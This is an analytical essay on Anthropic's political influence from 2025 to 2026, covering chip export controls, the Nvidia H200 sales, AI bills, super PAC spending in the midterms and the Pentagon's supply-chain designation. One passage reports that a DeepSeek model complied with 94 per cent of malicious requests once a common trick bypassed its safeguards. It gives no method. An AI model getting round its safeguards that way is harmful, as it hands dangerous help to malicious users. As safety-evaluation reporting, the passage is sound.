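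In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) describes the conditions the Commerce Department set in January, which included outside review of the chips and limits linked to sales in America. The government would also take 25 per cent of the revenue, which gave it a financial interest in approving sales under a rule meant to protect security.

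Amodei attacked the decision at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. He told Bloomberg, "I think this is crazy," and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). The comparison is exaggerated, since the H200 has many harmless uses and Nvidia was already selling a better generation of chips elsewhere. But he was criticising both the president and one of Anthropic's investors in front of many of the world's business leaders.

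The next day the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review and block licences for chip exports to China. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had endorsed a social media post claiming Amodei had hired former Biden staff to push the issue. Anthropic declined to comment on the claim or the bill, according to The Business Times' *US House panel advances bill to give Congress authority*.

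In February, Amodei met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then met privately with Elizabeth Warren, its leading Democrat. That day Warren announced that she and the Republican Jim Banks would introduce a Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* reported that the House bill included a two-year ban on sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200.

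Anthropic made its most detailed case for the controls in May 2026, in the paper *2028*. *2028* described two possible futures. If Washington closed the loopholes, America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Otherwise, the two countries would be roughly level by 2028, and authoritarian governments would help to shape the rules for AI. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and foreign data centres, more money for enforcement, action against distillation, and government help in selling American AI abroad.

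### The Nvidia affair

The administration had approved sales of nearly 880,000 chips by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped by then. In July an American official described shipments as "minimal", and Nvidia later stopped supplying the H200 to China. A *New York Times* investigation, cited by Lau and colleagues, found that some approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military.

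Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, was suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips. Leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include three measures in the final text, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

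- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of revealing their location or otherwise preventing diversion.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, first by negotiating with allies and then by imposing American rules on their companies.

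Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures are likely to become law if they stay in the bill. But the ban only covers chips at least one generation above the H200, so it would not by itself stop the sales that Amodei called crazy, though Congress might gain a way to block those sales.

### Where Anthropic's influence can be traced

| Anthropic's request | Outcome by early December 2026 | Evidence of Anthropic's part |
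|---|---|---|
| Stop H20 sales (March 2025) | Trump banned them in April, then allowed them that summer | Timing only |
| Keep and strengthen the Diffusion Rule (April 2025) | The Commerce Department withdrew it in May | The request failed |
| Serve American buyers first (autumn 2025) | The Senate agreed, but negotiators removed the measure | Reported support, alongside two much larger companies |
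| Stop H200 sales (January 2026) | The government approved them; Nvidia later halted them | No public link |
| Cut off exports of better chips (January 2026) | The final defence bill is due to include a ban | Amodei's meetings with senators |
| Restrict access through foreign data centres (April 2025 and May 2026) | A November rule does so in part, and the defence bill goes further | Similar requests, but the White House added the provision to the bill |

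Warren's bill had been in development for months before her meeting with Amodei, which looks like Anthropic's clearest success. She described the bill as a reworking of the GAIN AI Act, which she and Banks had promoted the year before, and the House committee had already approved its own version almost unanimously. Warren said she and Amodei had a good conversation about keeping chips in America. He may have helped her with the timing or with winning over a Republican colleague, but she was already interested in the subject.

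Anthropic also tried to influence other members of Congress. *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit* (Thomas, 2026) describes a closed briefing that Jack Clark gave the House Homeland Security Committee in March 2026 on how people copy AI systems. The company had accused three Chinese developers of using Claude to improve their own models. It also gave $20 million to Public First Action, whose affiliate planned advertisements praising Senator Pete Ricketts for supporting export controls (Birnbaum, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*). Ricketts later sponsored the Match Act, but he had proposed a bill to preserve the chip controls in December 2025, two months before the donation.

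The Senate included the AI Overwatch Act in its defence bill in July 2026, well before the Nvidia scandal. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill* reported that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House in September to have the chip provisions removed. The same tactic had defeated the GAIN AI Act, but this time it failed, probably because of the scandal. Anthropic can claim some credit for building support for the controls, but it had nothing to do with the scandal that seems to have saved them.

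### Specialists who doubt the controls

Nvidia has long argued that export controls encourage China to build its own chips. But Nvidia would gain a great deal from selling in China, so independent critics are more useful sources.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese AI, makes a similar argument in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He thinks the controls may push China to develop its own advanced chips and the rest of the industry to rearrange its supply chains, which would weaken any later controls. Whether the controls are worth that risk depends on how soon AI transforms national power. If it happens within two years, a temporary lead could be decisive and China's later independence would matter little. If it takes a decade or more, China has time to recover, and the controls may have left it stronger.

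Ding expects a slower transition. His research found that economies and armies took decades to absorb each of more than ten earlier widely used technologies, such as electricity. He points out that Amodei warned in January 2025 of transformative AI by 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic's new paper moved the date to 2028.

Ding is right that a short deadline suits Anthropic's case, but his argument applies better to the use of AI than to its development. A cyberattack doesn't require an economy to reorganise around the technology. AI companies are also using their models to speed up their own research, which electricity companies could not do. A reader complained in a comment on the article that Ding barely considered this.

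Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips for years before the controls, and that Chinese manufacturers still can't make enough good ones. This reasonably answers the claim that the controls created China's chipmaking ambition, but it doesn't show that the controls haven't strengthened that ambition.

Other specialists object to particular measures. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that America would do better to expand clean energy for data centres, attract engineers and promote innovation. This objection is about how America should stay ahead, so it does not support the case for slowing AI development.

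### Whether slowing China is an offset

If the controls work, they slow Chinese AI developers. Because they act directly on the speed of AI development, they are closer to the harm Anthropic needs to offset than most of its other advocacy is. But Anthropic estimated in May that American models led Chinese ones by at least several months, so slowing Chinese developers delays when China gets each new capability without changing when that capability first appears.

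A developer that reaches a capability second can still be dangerous. Chinese developers often release open-weight models, whose safeguards a user can remove. According to Anthropic, American government testers found that one DeepSeek model obeyed 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. If only a few companies have a model that can find software vulnerabilities for an extra year, other people have that year to repair their software before criminals get something similar. This is the best safety argument for the controls, and it doesn't depend on American companies using their lead for the public good.

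Anthropic also says a large lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. This is sensible, since a country that is barely ahead will hesitate to slow down. A country with a 12-month lead could easily stay ahead despite the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November, or a much longer one if Congress imposed it on everybody.

But OpenAI puts more pressure on Anthropic than China does. Whenever another developer has matched one of Anthropic's record-setting models, OpenAI has done so first, within three months. Chip controls don't affect that contest, so they would create breathing room only if American developers also agreed to slow down or a law made them. Amodei now wants such a law, but the controls are much closer to passing.

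Export controls might even speed up American developers. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic wrote that supply limited how much computing power American companies could get. If Nvidia can't sell a chip in China, it can sell it in the United States or use the same factory time to make a better one. The GAIN AI Act would have written this into law by giving American buyers priority. Moving scarce chips from the second-place developers to the leaders may bring the next capability sooner, which would add to the harm Anthropic has to offset.

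Anthropic's policy contribution must also be one it couldn't have made without building frontier models. Two administrations had imposed chip controls before Claude went on sale, and Anthropic hired people who had worked on them under Biden. Those people could have argued for the same policy from a think tank, though without evidence that Chinese companies were copying Claude. That evidence matters most for rules on distillation.

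### What the controls cost Anthropic and what it gains

Anthropic has held this position against some of its own interests. Amodei kept criticising chip sales after Nvidia, a supplier Anthropic can't easily replace, agreed to invest in the company. In 2025 one of Anthropic's advisers also opposed a deal to send American AI technology to the Gulf states. Albergotti reported that this and the company's lobbying on state laws angered White House staff. That September, Anthropic stopped selling Claude to any company more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever it was based. Giving up some of its own sales makes its lobbying for a ban on other companies' sales more credible.

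Anthropic also stands to gain from chip controls, because Chinese developers sell cheaper models that compete with Claude, and stricter rules on chips and distillation would hold them back. Amazon, which supported the GAIN AI Act too, is a major investor in Anthropic and provides much of its computing power. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* noted that the bill would have given large American technology companies priority access to chips. Anthropic's concern about China may still be sincere, but its support for chip controls is a poor test of whether it will seek laws against its own interests.

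In July 2025 *Wired* published a leaked memo in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should benefit from its success. He still opposed putting large data centres for training AI in the region, because whoever hosts the chips might gain control over the technology.

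That distinction is coherent, because a shareholder without a vote has much less power over a model than a government with the computers on its territory. But the memo shows that Anthropic was willing to take money from authoritarian governments only two months after news broke that its adviser had opposed their chip deal. The money would also help it build larger models, so in this case the company was willing to relax its principles in a way that would speed up AI development.

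### The argument that America must race

Anthropic usually defends chip controls by saying that America has to win. In its 2025 submission, it wrote of "AI dominance" and predicted that the first country to build powerful AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. This language may have been the best way to persuade the Trump administration. It also gives opponents of regulation their favourite argument, because any rule that slows American companies can seem to help China. In 2024 an Anthropic spokesperson said that SB 1047 could harm America's competitive position in AI. Sacks later said much the same about Amodei's proposals for testing models.

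Anthropic's *2028* warns that closely matched competitors would feel pressure to skip safety work, and that governments might avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. It concludes that America should be further ahead. But Anthropic has also written that the competition will be a continuing contest for advantage with no finish line. If so, it is hard to see when a leader could feel safe enough to use its lead to be more cautious, since someone could always argue that another year ahead would be better.

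Ding doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites a theoretical study by Armstrong and colleagues of teams racing to build AI, in which each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams makes the outcome worse when capability matters little, but can improve it when capability matters more. The result depends on the model's assumptions and is not specific to China, but it undermines the idea that having fewer close competitors always reduces risk.

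The controls may also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Anthropic argues that China will cooperate on safety more readily if America has a large advantage, and Amodei's September essay called for both cooperation and continued controls. ChinAI argues the opposite. One way to verify a limit on training would be to build monitoring into the chips. China would have to trust that monitoring, and the longer America uses chips against it, the stronger its reason to buy or build chips that Americans can't inspect.

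## Whether being a frontier developer buys political influence

Anthropic has lobbied for state laws, a federal law and tighter chip controls, and each time others were asking for much the same thing. This lobbying counts in favour of building frontier models only if Anthropic changes policy in ways that a nonprofit, a university or a smaller company could not. It might do this through its knowledge, its money or the example it sets.

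### Expertise and access

Amodei can get meetings with senators. After he spoke to Republican senators in February 2026, Thom Tillis of North Carolina told Axios that Amodei thought any preemption of state AI laws had to come with "something to follow it", and added, "I think he's right." Seven months earlier, Tillis had cast the only vote against removing the moratorium on state laws, so he may have changed his mind. But he didn't say that Amodei was the reason, and by then Congress had twice declined to override state laws without a federal standard.

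Other companies get meetings too. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, built a close relationship with President Trump and lobbied him for months before the administration agreed to H200 sales. Huang therefore had access to the person who could make the decision, while Amodei was talking to senators.

Anthropic had access to lawmakers well before it was large or in the lead. It first registered to lobby in 2023. In the quarter when Amodei testified to the Senate, it spent at least $50,000 on lobbying, while Meta spent $5.1 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4 at the time, but the senators still invited Amodei, along with two professors who had no commercial model. This suggests that Anthropic could have kept much of its access if its models had stayed some way behind the frontier, and it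 would have sped up AI less.

The case for staying at the frontier is stronger when a warning depends on evidence that only a leading developer has. A think tank can argue that AI may soon help hackers, but it can't test an unreleased model to find out. METR's staff now see a lot of this evidence, but only because Anthropic gave them access. If a law gave independent evaluators the same access to every developer, lawmakers would rely less on the companies for it.

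Congressional offices also asked to see Anthropic's June framework written as a bill, but nonprofits have this kind of access too. Fathom, for instance, helped develop the licensed-evaluator idea used in the FRONTIER Act.

### Lobbying budgets

Anthropic has a much clearer advantage over nonprofits in money. Under American tax law, a charity that chooses to have its lobbying measured by spending can spend at most $1 million a year on it. Anthropic spent more than twice that in three months of 2026. Charities, which include most private universities, also may not support candidates. Campaigners can avoid the lobbying limit by setting up a separate organisation, as the Center for AI Safety did with its Action Fund, but they still have to raise the money.

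Federal filings show that in 2024 Anthropic spent about $720,000 on lobbying, OpenAI $1.8 million and Meta over $24 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that filings for the next quarter showed $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. The comparison with Nvidia is rough because it uses a different legal definition of lobbying. Its spending had already risen from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025.

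Anthropic therefore spends more on lobbying than OpenAI, its closest rival, but less than the largest technology companies. Apple spent $3.1 million in the same quarter, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

These totals don't show what the money was for. Anthropic's latest filing listed the AI Overwatch Act, but also children's online safety, a bill to make data centres pay for their electricity, and Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence". Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a filing doesn't show whether a company supports the bills it lists or whether its spending got the result it wanted.

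### Why it is easier to block a law than to pass one

Research on lobbying gives some reason to doubt that a bigger budget wins. *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 book by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists, covers 98 issues in Washington, drawn at random from what lobbyists were working on and followed for about four years each. It also draws on interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials. On roughly 60 per cent of the issues, policy didn't change at all. The side with more money was only slightly more likely to win, partly because rich and poor groups often ended up on the same side. Defending existing policy was by far the greatest advantage.

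Money may still buy influence. Existing policy reflects earlier contests that rich groups may have won, and the issues in the study had attracted lobbyists from the start. AI is also newer and more prominent than most issues Congress deals with. But the finding fits the record on AI fairly well. Both the industry and Anthropic have needed Congress to act, and neither has succeeded. The industry tried to override state laws through the budget bill and then the defence bill, and Anthropic wants a federal safety law.

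Anthropic's lobbying probably had the best chance of succeeding when it opposed a proposal, as with the moratorium. But Anthropic can claim less credit toward an offset for helping to defeat proposals that were likely to fail anyway. Opponents also lose their advantage when a president can act alone, as Trump did when he allowed the H200 sales and ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws without a vote in Congress.

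The Democrats' victory in November doesn't remove the difficulty, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster and the Democrats will have 56. A spokesman for Leading the Future, the main political group opposing strict AI rules, made this point after the election, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Even if every Democrat backs a bill, opponents can block it without a veto from Trump by keeping enough Republicans on their side.

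### The midterm elections

Both sides also tried to change who sits in Congress, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in 2025 with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others. Public First, founded by the former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, supports stricter rules. Its policy arm, Public First Action, opposes preemption without a strong federal standard and favours controls on chip exports, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

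Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said that both donations were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", although many people had assumed that the first would pay for election advertising. Using their own money, Amodei donated $1 million to a Public First super PAC and several employees gave another $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

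The restriction matters less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for an organisation's research and educational campaigns, other donors can put more of their money into elections. But the restriction does prevent Anthropic from taking direct credit for the candidates who won. The $40 million was a small sacrifice, equal to about five and a half hours of the company's revenue at the rate reported for July.

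| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | Light national rules that override state laws |
| Spending on the midterms | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 | 41, with two races uncalled at the time |
| Alex Bores's primary | About $15 million for him | About $8 million against him |

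NDTV Profit reported the spending and results. Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's, but many were running in safe seats and had little record on AI. Public First helped elect two legislators who know the subject well: Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener. If Wiener now gets a strong federal bill through the House, the money spent on his campaign could be worth far more than most lobbying. But he was already a well-known state senator, so he might have won without it.

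The two networks fought most directly over Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. In June, Micah Lasher beat him by about 39 per cent to 35. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* counts more than $19 million in spending by groups that wanted stricter AI rules, over twice what Leading the Future spent. It puts the Public First network's share at $13 million, a little below NDTV Profit's figure.

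It is hard to tell how the money affected the result, though it looks like a clear defeat for the safety groups. Lasher was the favourite from the start. The retiring congressman and the governor both endorsed him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to support him. Bores's chance of winning on a prediction market was 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 per cent the day before the vote. The attacks on him may have raised his profile and brought in donors who would otherwise have ignored him. Lasher promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either AI company.

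Leading the Future wanted to show other politicians that regulating AI could end their careers, but this may have backfired. Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days up to 30 June, a period that included the primary, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). After OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

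Donors can't always control the politicians they help. Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Public First reduced this risk by choosing people who already agreed with it. It told the Los Angeles Times (*'I got crushed'*, 2026) that it supported Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, because she had "worked the issue" of AI regulation. Her existing views make her a more reliable ally, but they also mean the money didn't change her mind.

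Public opinion probably mattered more than either network. Two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes both networks as having largely withdrawn from direct support for candidates in most general elections, so the networks can't explain much of the Democratic wave. Stricter rules are now popular, which should make a company's lobbying for them more successful but also less necessary.

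Election money also doesn't have to come from a frontier developer. Chris Larsen, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, funded a group that spent $3.3 million supporting Bores. Many of Public First's donors are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how much of its money comes from people who got rich on Anthropic's shares. If much of it does, Anthropic's success has funded a good deal of the campaign for regulation, though the same AI boom also enriched the donors opposing that campaign.

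### Practices that later became law

The best example of Anthropic's influence may be its Responsible Scaling Policy, because a nonprofit can recommend a safety practice but can't show that a developer can operate under it. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within eight months. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write such policies. California passed a law in 2025 requiring large developers to publish them, and New York and Illinois followed.

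The idea then reached Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that required large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", the term SB 53 uses. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) shows that the draft also used California's thresholds to define a catastrophe.

The order of events fits Karnofsky's hope that company policies would serve as prototypes for law. But METR shares the credit, and nobody has published a history that traces the wording of any statute back to Anthropic. Legislators also adopted only part of the prototype. They required companies to publish a plan, which took little effort, but not to stop training when their safeguards were inadequate.

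Embedded evaluators could provide a better test. In October 2026, a month after Amodei promised to bring them in, Charlie Bullock said he expected members of Congress to introduce "embedded auditor bills" in the coming months (quoted by thezvi). If one of these becomes law and draws on Anthropic's arrangement with METR, the company will have a strong claim to have influenced it. The summer's break-ins would have contributed too, since they made outside supervision look much more urgent.

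### What outsiders achieved

People without a frontier model have done a lot of the work on AI safety laws. Nonprofits sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and began work on them months before Anthropic took a position on either. So outsiders have been at least as good as Anthropic at getting bills started. But they couldn't make SB 1047 acceptable to the governor, even with Anthropic's amendments.

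Academics may have had more influence on SB 53 than any company. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley led Newsom's working group with Cuéllar, and Wiener rewrote his bill to follow their report. Newsom had asked for their advice, an advantage that companies find hard to get. But he vetoed SB 1047 even though the professors Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

Employees have also acted without their companies. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies in a public letter not to punish people who warn the public about risks. That September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading developers, including Anthropic, asked Newsom to sign SB 1047. Amodei had not asked him to do so in his own letter, and Newsom didn't sign the bill. SB 53 later gave some safety staff the kind of protection that the June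 signatories wanted, though it isn't clear that their letter was the reason.

The example of these employees doesn't clearly support either side of the argument. They could speak with authority because they worked on frontier models, so their influence depended on some company building those models, though it didn't have to be Anthropic. If Anthropic had never existed, many of its staff might have worked at OpenAI or Google and signed the same letters, or put pressure on their employer as OpenAI's staff did over Bores. But they might have found it harder to speak out at a company whose leaders were less worried about safety.

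Anthropic's most distinctive contribution is that it can vouch, as an AI company, that a rule is workable. This should matter most when a bill is close to becoming law and the industry is warning that the bill will do great damage. SB 1047 was in that position in September 2024, and Anthropic withheld its endorsement.

### When the government turned on Anthropic

A developer's position in Washington can also become a liability. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop restrictions meant to stop the military from using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused it of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

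Anthropic went to court in California and Washington, D.C. That summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could keep a designation made under a different rule. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national security work. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the law depended on what the company did, not why. The ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government, and Anthropic said it was considering another appeal.

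The government went further in June, when it blocked Anthropic's most powerful models because of concerns about cybersecurity. The ban on foreign nationals covered even some of the company's own employees. Baeza Garcia (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that the government lifted the block after the company added more safeguards. Two days before the block, Anthropic had asked Congress to create this sort of government power to stop a model, but with procedures that the block lacked.

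White House staff had disliked Anthropic for at least a year before this. Albergotti reported in May 2025 that officials complained that the company had hired people from the Biden administration, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic also employed former Republican staff, but that didn't reassure the officials. Hiring former officials can bring a company useful contacts but lose it goodwill when the other party takes power.

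This record is good evidence of Anthropic's independence. The company lost military business because it wouldn't loosen its rules on what Claude may do, and it kept arguing for state laws and chip controls that the White House opposed. A company that only wanted favours would have given in. But the military dispute was about Anthropic's own product, so it is better evidence of the company's principles than of its willingness to accept laws it doesn't like.

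Anthropic had little influence over the executive branch in 2025 and 2026. It failed to save the Diffusion Rule, stop the H200 approvals or prevent Trump's campaign against state laws. OpenAI was much friendlier to the White House and announced a vast data-centre project with Trump the day after his inauguration. But Congress hasn't passed the preemption of state laws that OpenAI wanted, so Anthropic might not have gained much by being more agreeable.

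Anthropic's history of fighting Trump may help it with Democrats in the new Congress, who will run the committees that write AI bills. Many of them campaigned against technology companies that had courted Trump. But many of those Democrats distrust the whole industry, and Anthropic still needs Republican votes in the Senate. It could easily become too associated with one party to persuade the other.

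More seriously, the government's hostility may have changed what Anthropic asks for. Like Piper, thezvi thought fear of the government had shaped the October draft. A nonprofit has no model for the president to suspend, so it can ask for a strong emergency power without worrying about being the first target. In that respect, building frontier models makes Anthropic a less reliable advocate for the rules it may be best placed to explain.

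### How to measure Anthropic's influence

For a 2024 paper, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies shape American rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten were concerned that companies influence academics, for instance by funding research, which is a reason not to treat professors as completely independent. The experts mostly worried that companies would get no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others.

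The interviews record only the beliefs of 17 experts, so they can't establish how much any company achieves. But if the experts are right about agenda-setting, the public record omits a large part of Anthropic's influence, good and bad. A lobbying report wouldn't show whether Amodei's testimony had made senators worry about biological weapons, or whether they had stopped considering licensing because no company would support it.

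The most useful evidence would be successive drafts of a bill, with a dated list of who asked for each change. SB 1047 comes closest, because Anthropic's letter is public and anyone can compare it with the amendments. Legislators and their staff could also say what they would have done without the company, preferably after they had left office and no longer needed its support. A researcher could collect every serious bill on frontier AI, record what each company and nonprofit wanted, and check which of them got it, much as Baumgartner and his colleagues did for other subjects.

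There are still too few bills for that to work well. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which Anthropic hadn't endorsed, and signed SB 53, which it had, but SB 53 was also much weaker and followed his own advisers' report. Much of the other evidence is private. Congress has exempted itself from the Freedom of Information Act, and federal lobbying reports don't have to name the members a company met or the changes it asked for. The people who talk publicly have reasons to exaggerate Anthropic's influence. Wiener wanted to encourage an ally, while Sacks wanted to blame Anthropic for state laws he disliked.

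Anthropic could provide a lot of this evidence by publishing every amendment it requests and every draft it gives to a legislator, after a short delay if negotiations require one. If Anthropic had published its federal draft itself, independent experts could have pointed out the problems before the company offered it to Congress.
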